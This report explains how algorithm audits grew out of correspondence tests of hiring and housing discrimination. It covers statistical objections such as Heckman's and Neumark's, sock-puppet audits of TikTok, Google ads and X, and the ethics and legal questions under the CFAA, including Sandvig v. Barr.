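# Algorithm audits and their origin in correspondence tests of discrimination

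## How a correspondence test detects discrimination

In this report, an algorithm audit is a systematic test of how an algorithm behaves, carried out by people outside the organisation that runs it. Researchers now audit recommenders, advertising systems and language models in this way. The method comes from the audit study, a field experiment in which researchers pose as job applicants, tenants or customers to measure discrimination. A correspondence test is an audit study done in writing, with fictitious applications that are equivalent except for one signalled trait, such as race. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies to examine internet platforms. They borrowed a causal argument that social scientists had developed for studying employers and landlords, and its conditions are easiest to see in that setting.

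Correspondence tests address a problem of missing information. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, start from two American figures from the late 1990s: Black workers were twice as likely as White workers to be unemployed, and those with jobs earned nearly 25% less. A researcher can use survey data to compare people with the same schooling and experience, but the employer also saw references and interviews that the survey doesn't record. Any remaining difference could be due to discrimination or to something only the employer saw. Adding more variables helps, but researchers can't know what is still missing. Asking employers directly is no better. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes the audit study as a tool for questions that people tend to answer in ways that make them look good.

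An experimenter who writes the application knows everything the employer sees, and can draw the applicant's name at random. Suppose one résumé has an awkward gap in it that puts employers off. Under random assignment it is as likely to go out under the name Emily Walsh as under Lakisha Washington, so on average it drags down both groups' replies equally. The same holds for every other feature of the résumé, including those the experimenter never noticed. The callback gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' rates of positive reply, therefore estimates the effect of the name. (The employers do not know that they are in an experiment, which raises ethical questions of its own.)

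### From testers to letters

Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (2002), write that British sociologists developed the technique. For a study published in 1968, W. W. Daniel sent matched actors to English employers and landlords. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke posted matched letters of application instead. In the United States, testing began with housing. Saltman (1979), in *Housing Discrimination*, recalls that ten years earlier competent scholars had thought racial discrimination impossible to measure directly. Local volunteer groups then conducted audits for seven years, and in 1977 the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid $1 million for a nationwide audit.

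American hiring audits of around 1990 also used people. The organisers paired a Black or Hispanic tester with a White one of similar age, height, weight and dialect, trained the two for several days and sent both to apply for the same job. The weakness of this method is that other differences between the two testers can affect the result. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, set out the results of three such audits pair by pair, and those from Denver are hard to attribute to employers. In one Denver pair's 53 attempts, the Black tester alone got the job ten times and the White tester alone never did. Those ten were among only twelve cases in the Denver audit that favoured the Black applicant. In another pair's 18 attempts, the White tester alone got the job five times and the Black tester alone never did.

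Testers also knew the purpose of the study. In one audit, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects unfair treatment may unintentionally behave in a way that causes it. The sociologist Robin Ward made this complaint about the British tests as early as 1969. The British researchers hired professional actors to address the problem of matching, but actors and training cost money. A small budget means few pairs, so one bad match can decide the result.

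Letters avoid most of these problems. They involve no tester whose expectations could affect the result, the researcher can publish them for others to inspect, and each additional letter costs very little. However, letters test only the first stage of hiring.

### The Boston and Chicago experiment

Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted on two job-search websites more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool before assigning new names. They added a few extras to the better résumés, such as a certificate, an honour or a foreign language, to widen the difference in quality. To keep the fictitious applicants distinct from the real ones, they swapped résumés between the two cities, substituting local schools and employers.

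The researchers used birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to choose the names whose frequency differed most between Black and White babies. To check that people associated each name with the intended race, they asked thirty respondents per name, in public places in Chicago, to guess the person's race. They dropped names that failed this check, such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black by frequency but which many people do not perceive that way.

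Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They sent most advertisers four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own telephone number, with a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the matching race and sex. When an employer left a message inviting an applicant to interview, the researchers used the names in the message to identify the résumé. They could not receive replies by post because the addresses were invented, but personnel managers told them that employers hardly ever send interview invitations that way.

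Résumés with White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The gap is 3.20 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.5. An applicant with a White-sounding name had to answer about ten advertisements to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black-sounding name had to answer about fifteen. An additional year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White-sounding name raised it by as much as roughly eight additional years of experience.

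Discrimination looks milder when counted by advertisement instead of by résumé. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, 8.4% favoured the White names and 3.5% the Black names. Heckman had seen the same pattern in the in-person audits, where employers in Chicago and Denver treated the two testers alike about 86% of the time. He concluded that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination", but the raw counts suggest a different reading.

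| Test | Source | Cases | Nobody succeeded | Equal success | White favoured | Black favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person, Chicago | Heckman | 197 | 147 | 22 | 19 | 9 |
| In person, Washington | Heckman | 241 | 141 | 40 | 46 | 14 |
| In person, Denver | Heckman | 145 | 103 | 23 | 7 | 12 |
| Written, Boston and Chicago | Bertrand and Mullainathan | 1,323 | 1,103 | 63 | 111 | 46 |

Most of the employers counted as treating applicants equally called none of them, which shows no preference either way. A preference for one group shows only in discordant pairs, where one application succeeds and its match fails, or, when each advertisement receives four résumés, in advertisements where one group gets more calls than the other. In the written test, 220 employers called at least one applicant. Of these, 63 called equal numbers from each group, 111 called more applicants with White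 names, and 46 called more with Black names.

It would be just as wrong to say that 8.4% of employers discriminate. An employer with one interview slot and four decent résumés has to favour somebody, so many advertisements would draw uneven callbacks by chance alone. But chance would favour each group about equally often, and it is very unlikely to produce a split of 111 advertisements to 46.

### Which employers produce the gap

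An average across employers does not show whether most discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. To find out, researchers have to test the same employer many times. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies, most of them in the Fortune 500 and the rest subsidiaries of Fortune 500 firms. They aimed to apply to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name in each pair.

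Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the gap is 2.1 percentage points. In the raw figures, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White-sounding names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap is about 9% of the contact rate for Black-sounding names, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment. Much of that difference arises because these employers contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants, so a gap of similar size in points is a much smaller fraction of the contact rate. They also suggest that very large firms may be less biased than the employers in earlier tests.

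The gap varied widely across companies. Sampling error makes firms look more different than they are, so Kline and colleagues subtracted the part of the spread it would produce. The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest for less than 5%. The Gini coefficient for these lost contacts, which would be 0 if every firm contributed equally and 1 if a single firm contributed everything, is about 0.40, close to that for household income in the United States. The researchers also identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one firm in the 23.

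Gaps varied little between the outside vendors whose systems ran the firms' hiring websites, so screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some firms had larger gaps than others. The gender gap averaged almost exactly zero, but it varied more between firms than the racial gap did. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the discrimination.

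### What a name signals, and what a callback is worth

Random assignment shows that the name caused the gap, but not what employers inferred from the name. "Latoya" or "Tyrone" may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one, and if so, employers who cared only about class would produce the same gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used mothers' education to test whether class explains the gap. If it does, Black-sounding names associated with better-educated mothers should get more callbacks, but they did not. Among mothers of Black boys, 53% of those with a son named Leroy had finished high school, compared with 77% of those with a son named Rasheed, yet Leroy got callbacks 9.4% of the time and Rasheed 3.0%. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative within all four groups of race and sex, ranging from almost zero for White male names to about −0.6 for Black male names.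 A good address also helped Black-sounding names no more than White-sounding ones, though one would expect it to help them more if employers were worried about background.

This evidence is decent but thin. Each group had only nine names, with around 70 résumés for each male name, and none of the four correlations is statistically significant. The much larger experiment of Kline and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since it found no detectable difference between first names of the same race and sex. Neither check can rule out that employers attach the same class stereotype to every Black-sounding name. That may not matter much for American law because, as Kline and colleagues note, an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision has nominally broken the Civil Rights Act, whatever the reason. The tests also do not measure how employers treat the many Black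 Americans who do not have distinctively Black names.

Correspondence tests measure callbacks, and Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they cannot convert their callback gap into a difference in hiring or pay. Their study also relied on newspaper advertisements, so it leaves out people who find work through friends. Fewer interviews should mean fewer offers, but bias at the interview could add to the gap or partly offset it, and a test that ends at the callback cannot measure that bias.

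### Heckman's variance objection

The most serious objection holds even if the names signal only race. Heckman, who first raised it with Peter Siegelman in 1993, pointed out that employers set a minimum standard and call applicants who seem likely to meet it, rather than rewarding quality in proportion. If x is the quality visible on the résumé, u is the quality that does not show there, and c is the minimum standard, an applicant passes when x + u is at least c.

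Two groups might both have a u that is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B. The employer applies the same bar to both. If the bar is 1 unit above the résumé's quality, an applicant needs a u of at least 1 to pass. Because u is more spread out in group B, more of its members reach that level, and 21.2% of them pass compared with 15.9% of group A. Group B's pass rate is a third higher even though the employer favours neither group. If the researcher instead sends a stronger résumé, so that the bar is 1 unit below its quality, only applicants with a u below −1 fail. Group B has more of those too, so 78.8% of its members pass compared with 84.1% of group A. Changing only the résumé has reversed which group does better. This is why Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

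An employer reading a letter cannot see u, so the objection holds only if employers have some belief about how widely each group varies and judge the odds accordingly. Riach and Rich were unconvinced. They asked the critics to name the unseen traits that mattered, and until then returned the Scottish verdict of "not proven". Their demand for evidence is fair, but it does not refute the arithmetic behind the objection.

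Random assignment still works in this example, so the name causes the difference in callback rates for those particular résumés. But that difference does not establish a penalty that employers would impose on applicants in general.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), found a way to repair that step. He writes the chance of a callback as

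- White applicants: Φ[(βx − c) / σ_W]
- Black applicants: Φ[(βx + γ − c) / σ_B]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, β is the weight employers give to visible quality, and σ_W and σ_B are the two groups' spreads in unseen quality. Researchers want to estimate γ, which is negative if employers mark Black applicants down. When all the résumés are equally good, researchers have only two callback rates, and a low rate for Black applicants could come from γ or from σ_B.

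Using résumés of differing quality resolves the ambiguity, because a more spread-out group responds less to improvement. In the example above, the stronger résumé raised group A's rate from 15.9% to 84.1% and group B's from 21.2% to 78.8%. On the bell curve, A moved from −1 to +1, a distance of 2, and B moved from −0.8 to +0.8, a distance of 1.6. B's spread is therefore 2/1.6 = 1.25 times A's. Once this ratio is known, γ can be calculated.

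Bertrand and Mullainathan happened to send résumés of two qualities, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. The gap is 3.0 percentage points in a standard analysis and 2.4 to 2.7 in his model. His figure combines a penalty of 5.4 to 8.6 points through γ with an offsetting gain of 2.8 to 6.2 points from a wider spread among Black applicants. If he is right, the original experiment understated the discrimination. But his estimates are imprecise. The difference in spread is not statistically significant, and only one of his four main estimates of the penalty is more than two standard errors from zero.

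The correction also assumes that β is the same for both groups, and Bertrand and Mullainathan gave a reason to doubt this. In their data, a better résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Neumark interprets the smaller increase as a sign of a wider spread. Bertrand and Mullainathan had suspected a simpler explanation, in which β differs by race because some employers with many résumés to read may stop reading one when they reach a Black-sounding name, so the credentials below it have little effect.

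Neumark offers a partial check of the assumption. If only the spread differs, the effect of every qualification should be smaller by the same proportion for Black applicants, and he could not reject this in the data. When he ran simulations in which the assumption was false, the estimate of discrimination was too large or too small but never had the wrong sign, and it stayed at zero when there was no discrimination. To use the method, later experimenters need only deliberately vary the quality of the résumés they send, whereas many had tried to make all their applicants equally good.

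## Auditing a platform with fake accounts and scraping

In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised booking system that it had developed with IBM. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on most airlines. Employees at American noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one, so they picked sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights. They called this "screen science". The first result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. Complaints from agents and competitors led to antitrust investigations. Robert Crandall, the company's president, told Congress that American had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

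Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) begin their proposal, *Auditing Algorithms*, with this case, but they doubt that disclosure would work on a modern platform. A search engine is a large body of code written by a team of engineers, and no line in it tells the computer to discriminate by race. Its results also depend on data about the user, so harm may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Reddit, a discussion site, had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Reddit kept a piece secret because publishing everything would also help spammers. The social network X has since published its recommendation code, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same objection, that outsiders cannot verify how the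 system behaves without the model weights and the live data.

That leaves outsiders with the correspondence test's method of sending inputs and comparing what comes back. The classic audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords or employers, none of whom mattered much individually. Kline and colleagues later showed that researchers can also use letters to identify particular companies that discriminate. Online, however, one company may hold nearly the whole market. Google's share of search was as high as 98% in some countries when Sandvig and colleagues wrote. They expected an algorithm audit to resemble investigative reporting more than a survey, and expected the company to fight it.

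Testing a single platform also has a statistical disadvantage, because every reply comes from the same company. An experimenter who runs 1,000 accounts on it can't average over the quirks of many employers, as one who writes to 1,300 of them can, and the company may change its system halfway through or recognise the test accounts.

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit a platform, and only the last two let a researcher assign a trait at random.

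| Design | What the researcher manipulates | What the researcher can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit: read the algorithm | Nothing | How the rules are written | Behaviour depends on data as well as code, and companies keep the code secret |
| Noninvasive user audit: survey users, or collect their results with consent | Nothing | Differences between groups of users, but not their cause | Hard to recruit a varied sample, and people misremember |
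| Scraping audit: send repeated automated requests | The requests, without random assignment | What the platform returns, but not why | No causal inference, and legal risk |
| Sock-puppet audit: run fictitious users by script | The users' traits and behaviour | The effect of a trait on what the platform shows | Legal risk, and false data entering the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit: recruit people as testers | What the testers do or pretend to be | The effect of a trait, if the researcher assigns it | Cost |

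Scraping is useful for listing what a platform contains. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix pages one after another and counted 76,897 categories of film, including "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". But a count like that can't show whether a viewer's sex or race changes what Netflix recommends. The researcher needs two users who differ in only one respect to test that.

A sock-puppet audit tests a platform with fake accounts run by programs. Sandvig and colleagues call it "essentially a classic audit study" in which programs replace the hired actors. A program has no expectations about discrimination, and two copies of it match better than any two human testers. It can also pose as someone with a trait people are reluctant to discuss, such as having HIV. In practice, the program also scrapes pages, because it has to record what the platform shows each account.

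Sandvig and colleagues nevertheless thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, mainly for legal reasons. A person paid to use a website seemed much less likely to break the law than a program doing the same thing, a distinction they found absurd. Researchers could, for example, pay people around the world to run the same search and save the results, which would vary location without deceiving anyone. Sandvig and colleagues expected legal trouble to make sock puppets unworkable in many important situations, but researchers have since used them on Google, YouTube, TikTok and X.

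### Running a sock-puppet audit

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) audited the For You feed, the stream of videos TikTok chooses for each user. They tested whether a user's location changes the feed.

1. Create the accounts. Each one gets a new email address, a random name and a date of birth, and starts in a browser with no history.
2. Vary one trait. One account connects through a server in France, for example, and its control twin through a server in the United States.
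3. Run the twins at the same time with the same script, since the pool of videos is always changing. Each account scrolled through 250 videos, watching each one to the end or for two minutes, whichever was shorter. It did this four times, with a break of about a day between runs.
4. Measure the noise floor by running two accounts that do not differ at all.
5. Compare the feeds. The trait has an effect only if the twins differ by more than the identical accounts do.

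The fourth step matters because identical accounts see very different videos. Mosnar and colleagues measured the similarity of two videos by dividing the number of hashtags they share by the number of distinct hashtags across the two. The feeds of two identical accounts had an average similarity of only 10%. The earlier study they were repeating had reported 35%, so the noise had grown a great deal in about three years. An auditor who skipped this step could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of living in France.

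Correspondence tests average out noise over many employers, but auditors with only a few accounts depend much more on how alike the paired accounts are. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), another TikTok audit, goes further than matching accounts by cloning them from a single initial run, so that the copies start with the same history.

### Gender and job advertisements

The best-known early experiment of this kind used many more accounts. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built a tool called AdFisher to test whether the gender users declare to Google affects the advertisements they see. In May 2014 they ran 1,000 simulated users, each a fresh browser. AdFisher randomly assigned each one to set its gender to female or male on Google's Ad Settings page. The simulated users then visited 100 popular employment websites and collected the Google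 advertisements on the *Times of India* site.

Their equipment could run only ten browsers at once, and advertisements change from hour to hour, so they worked in 100 blocks of ten and compared browsers only within a block. To find a difference without guessing in advance what it would be, they trained a classifier on the advertisements shown to 900 of the browsers and used it to predict the gender setting of the other 100. It was right 93% of the time. They then shuffled the gender labels within blocks a million times to estimate the probability of doing as well by chance. After correction for the number of experiments, it was below 0.00005.

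The shuffling shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. It doesn't require the browsers to be independent of one another, which they weren't, since they all drew on the same advertisers' budgets.

Most of the difference came from one career-coaching service that advertised executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed the service's two advertisements 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the setting caused the gap in that experiment.

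When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the two advertisements appeared 48 times instead of 2,170. All 48 went to the male group, but the overall difference was no longer statistically significant. Two variations that month and a May run in which the browsers skipped the employment sites also produced no significant difference. Findings like this one, which depend on one advertiser, can disappear when that advertiser changes its campaign.

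Another of their experiments held up better. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received advertisements for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, while the control group never received one. Three further versions of the experiment in July also found significant differences. The Ad Settings page, where Google is supposed to show users what it has inferred about them, listed nothing. These results do not prove that Google had inferred an addiction, because the browsers had also visited the centre's own website, and the centre may have been advertising to previous visitors.

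Datta and colleagues could not determine who was responsible for the gender gap. Google's system may have produced it, the advertiser may have asked to target men, or the two may have interacted in an unintended way. In a correspondence test, the researcher at least knows which employer did not call back.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) applied the paired design to age. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which here means using personal data to predict their interests. But the law counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so the definition excludes a video that a cosmetics company pays an influencer directly to make.

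The researchers paired an account with a declared user age of 16 or 17 with one with a declared user age of 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, German location and assigned interest. For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos. Then, for ten days in December 2025, both used TikTok for an hour a day at the same time, engaging with videos on their topic and skipping the rest. A language model classified which videos matched. Another model labelled the advertisements afterwards, and its labels for advertisement type matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

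The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. TikTok showed the remaining six accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. For each account, the researchers calculated a "profiling effect", which is the share of its advertisements that matched its interest minus the share on that topic among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The minor's account with an interest in gaming received 44 advertisements that TikTok was not paid for, and 41 were about gaming. The other two minors' accounts received 193 such advertisements and none were about gaming, so the profiling effect is 93 percentage points.

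| Interest | Paid-to-TikTok ads, minor | Paid-to-TikTok ads, adult | Profiling effect in other ads, minor | Profiling effect in other ads, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 86 points | 60 points |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 84 points | 67 points |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 93 points | 87 points |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok formally complies with the law while minors still receive highly targeted commercial content. The finding about targeting is well supported, but it is also expected, since an account that likes every gaming video will get more of them, including promotional ones. The researchers emphasise that the effect was five to eight times as large for minors as for adults, but they are comparing influencer and brand videos shown to minors with paid advertisements shown to adults. For influencer and brand videos alone, the adults' figures are not far below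 the minors'.

The evidence of compliance is weaker. It rests on 28 paid advertisements shown to minors, and 3 of the 7 shown to the minor's gaming account matched its interest, a statistically significant excess. The study also used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not measure how much the feeds of two identical 16-year-olds would differ. That matters for the beauty pair, where the minor saw more paid advertisements than the adult.

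### Repeating an audit

Mosnar and colleagues tested whether findings like these last. In January and February 2025 they reran earlier audits of what makes TikTok personalise a feed, chiefly one published in 2022 and another from 2024. The work took about nine person-months. One of the earlier teams had published incomplete code, and the other's code was no longer available. TikTok had added livestreams and many more advertisements, and it changed the structure of its pages several times during the work. It also banned five of their accounts before the audit ended and fifteen more afterwards.

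The earlier researchers had concluded that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching beyond about three-quarters of a video added little. Mosnar and colleagues instead found that watching had the strongest influence, especially when an account watched a video four times.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are other explanations. In at least one earlier study, the script sometimes spent less time watching the videos it was supposed to like than the others. In the new audit, the researchers requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law and found that the viewing history was almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. If TikTok never registered a follow, the audit could not measure its effect.

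The effect of location also shrank from very large to moderate when the researchers changed their measure of similarity. Under the original measure, the American control accounts had a similarity of 25% to 38% with one another, and most of the foreign accounts scored about a tenth of that. When the researchers instead counted any two videos with one matching hashtag as similar, the figures were 80% to 90% for the American accounts and around 65% for most comparisons involving foreign ones.

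One measure of the effect of watching gave the opposite result to the one expected. Personalisation should lead to more obscure videos, but when accounts watched a random selection for longer, the popularity of their videos fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the controls. The hashtag measure did show more personalisation when accounts watched for longer, but only by one or two percentage points, so the new ranking is not very firm either.

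Auditors can at least check that the platform has registered the trait, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that the names they used signalled race. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained ten accounts to appear left-leaning and ten to appear right-leaning, and left five untrained as controls. Before measuring anything else, they checked whether TikTok recommended videos that matched each account's politics. They retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. The results therefore apply only to accounts on which the training worked.

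### More realistic test accounts

A script that watches every video to the end, or likes everything with a certain hashtag, does not behave much like a person. A platform may treat it differently from a real user, in which case the audit measures an effect that no real user experiences. Signalling a trait through behaviour creates a second problem. If a "conservative" account follows conservative politicians and a "liberal" one follows liberals, the auditor cannot separate the platform's response to who the users are from its response to what they do.

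Morosini and colleagues tried to solve both problems by having a language model, GPT-4o, operate the accounts. They wrote 14 personas based on American census and polling data, and the model decided how each persona would react to every post: like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts with the same instructions. The researchers randomly divided these into four groups of 20, leaving one group unchanged and altering the apparent age, gender or location of the others. They then measured

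Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, S is the signal the platform receives, such as a birth date, and π is the persona's rule for behaving. E[ ] is the average over accounts. Because π is the same on both sides, any systematic difference comes from the signal and the platform's response to it. Datta and colleagues had already separated the effect of gender from that of behaviour by sending all their browsers to the same websites. Morosini and colleagues add behaviour that responds to what the platform shows the account.

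They ran the 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. Averaged over personas, the signals had little effect. Three signals and six kinds of content gave 18 estimates. Only two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they pointed in different directions. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as they did in Kline and colleagues' gender gap. Morosini and colleagues treat their result as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

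Nobody knows how closely GPT-4o imitates a person scrolling through X. This matters more for learning what real users see than for comparing accounts within a persona, which requires only consistent behaviour that is realistic enough to trigger personalisation. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a declared age when an account has little history.

### What the older audits had

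Vecchione, Levy and Barocas (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, make a broader criticism that better scripts do not answer. They argue that algorithm auditors adopted the name of the audit study without much of its tradition. Social scientists often worked with the communities that faced discrimination, as did the volunteer groups behind the early American housing audits, but algorithm auditors seldom do. Many also lack experimental control, because "audit" now refers to a variety of methods, some of which involve no experiment.

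Audits with fake accounts also lose two things that in-person testing provided. A tester who went to see a flat could follow the process from the first enquiry to the refusal and describe the experience afterwards. A log of advertisements covers only one step and includes no personal account. Correspondence tests had already given up part of this in exchange for better control.

The lost partnership looks easier to restore. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a community-informed audit, examines whether YouTube prioritizes colonial content in Kyrgyzstan. The researchers ran sock puppets on machines inside the country, with the browser language set to Kyrgyz, and recorded what YouTube recommended on the homepage, in search results, in the sidebar and through autoplay. They used each sock puppet only once so that its viewing history could not affect a later run.

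## What the law and research ethics allow an outside auditor to do

Researchers who run audit studies deceive the people they test, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and take up their time without asking. As Sandvig and colleagues point out, researchers also hope to show that some subjects behave immorally or break the law, and many published audits don't mention telling the subjects afterwards.

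Research ethics normally requires informed consent, but an employer who has agreed to a test for discrimination will not behave as usual. The standard defence of testing without consent draws on the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for research on people, which include weighing risks against benefits. Evidence of discrimination that nobody could get by asking may justify taking a few minutes of an employer's time.

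That defence fails if the question is trivial. In 2001 a Columbia business school professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants and falsely claimed that their food had poisoned him. His dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and the university for libel and emotional distress.

The computing time used by an online audit hardly burdens a large platform, but fake accounts can affect other users, for instance by adding likes and views to videos. To limit these effects in their TikTok audit, Mosnar and colleagues ran few accounts, concentrated on popular videos where one more view makes almost no difference, and afterwards undid whatever they could.

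Sandvig and colleagues complained in 2014 that the rules had become stricter since the 1970s, when American society let housing auditors lie to landlords and waste their time. Researchers who ran the same kind of test by computer risked prosecution, and some scholarly associations told members never to break a website's terms of service, which in effect let a company forbid tests of its own site. Sandvig and colleagues thought that moving discrimination into software therefore had "the net effect of protecting the wicked".

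"Auditing Algorithms" proposes "regulation toward auditability", meaning rules that let outsiders test a platform rather than only requiring it to disclose its code. It also calls for an exception in US computer crime law for audits in the public interest, ethics guidelines that weigh a company's terms of service against the value of the research, and funding for an "algorithm observatory" that would audit platforms routinely.

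### Fake accounts and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking statute, was the law that most worried the four researchers behind the 2014 proposal for algorithm audits. Its access provision makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every commercial website. The Act doesn't define authorisation. If a website's owner can define it through the terms of service, anyone who breaks those terms by signing up under a false name may be committing a federal crime. A lawyer had advised one of the four researchers that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

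In June 2016 Sandvig and his co-author Karrie Karahalios sued the government. Their fellow plaintiffs were a nonprofit journalism group and two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. The plaintiffs argued that the access provision violated their right to free speech. In 2018 the court dismissed all the claims except one, which concerned Wilson and Mislove's plan to create fake accounts.

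Wilson and Mislove were planning a correspondence test in which they would post fictitious jobs on hiring websites, create profiles for fictitious job seekers, and check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the candidates. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets. Every posting and profile would state that the job or person was not real, so that real applicants and employers would not waste time on it. Such a notice would ruin a test of human employers, but it does much less damage in a test of a ranking algorithm, because every profile carries the same notice and the comparison stays fair. It does make the accounts easier for the website to find and delete.

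The government replied that the researchers faced no credible threat of prosecution, but a senior Justice Department official testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible". In March 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. The court held that people access a computer without authorisation only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password that restricts entry to particular people. Wilson and Mislove would not be bypassing one, because they would log in with the usernames and passwords of their own test accounts and pay any fee the site charged.

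The judge, John Bates, gave several reasons for reading the Act narrowly. Few people read terms of service, which are long and change often, so the terms can't give fair warning of a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The Act's wording is ambiguous, and courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A narrow reading also let the court avoid deciding whether the First Amendment protects audits.

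Because the court found that the researchers' plan was not a crime, it dismissed the case as moot and issued no order against the government. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union acknowledge on ACLU of DC's page on *Sandvig v. Barr* that the ruling was one judge's opinion and would not have stopped a prosecution. The court also declined to say whether researchers may use a real business's details to pass a check, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder.

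The court also did not decide what happens when a company sends a researcher a letter demanding that the audit stop. In *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that criminal liability might begin with the first such letter. He wrote that he would not volunteer for the research team unless the websites cooperated.

The plaintiffs appealed, then dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the provision applies to people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, not to people who misuse information they are allowed to see.

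The ACLU of DC treats this as confirmation of its victory and gives a breach of terms of service as an example of what the Act does not cover. Most courts would probably now agree, but the Court itself did not go quite that far. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers can put information off-limits or whether contracts and policies can too.

A newer question is who is responsible when software operates the account. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI tool from buying goods for users on Amazon. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. In Techdirt's *9th circuit* archive, Mike Masnick takes the ruling to mean that a person, not the tool, does the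 accessing, and that the hard part is working out which person. When a language model runs an audit's test accounts, as in Morosini and colleagues' study of X, the researchers are the obvious candidates.

### Lawsuits by platforms

Platforms can still sue over conduct that is not a crime. The court in *Sandvig v. Barr* said that breaking terms of service may have consequences in civil law. The most likely claim is breach of contract. Goldman also mentions trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case a server.

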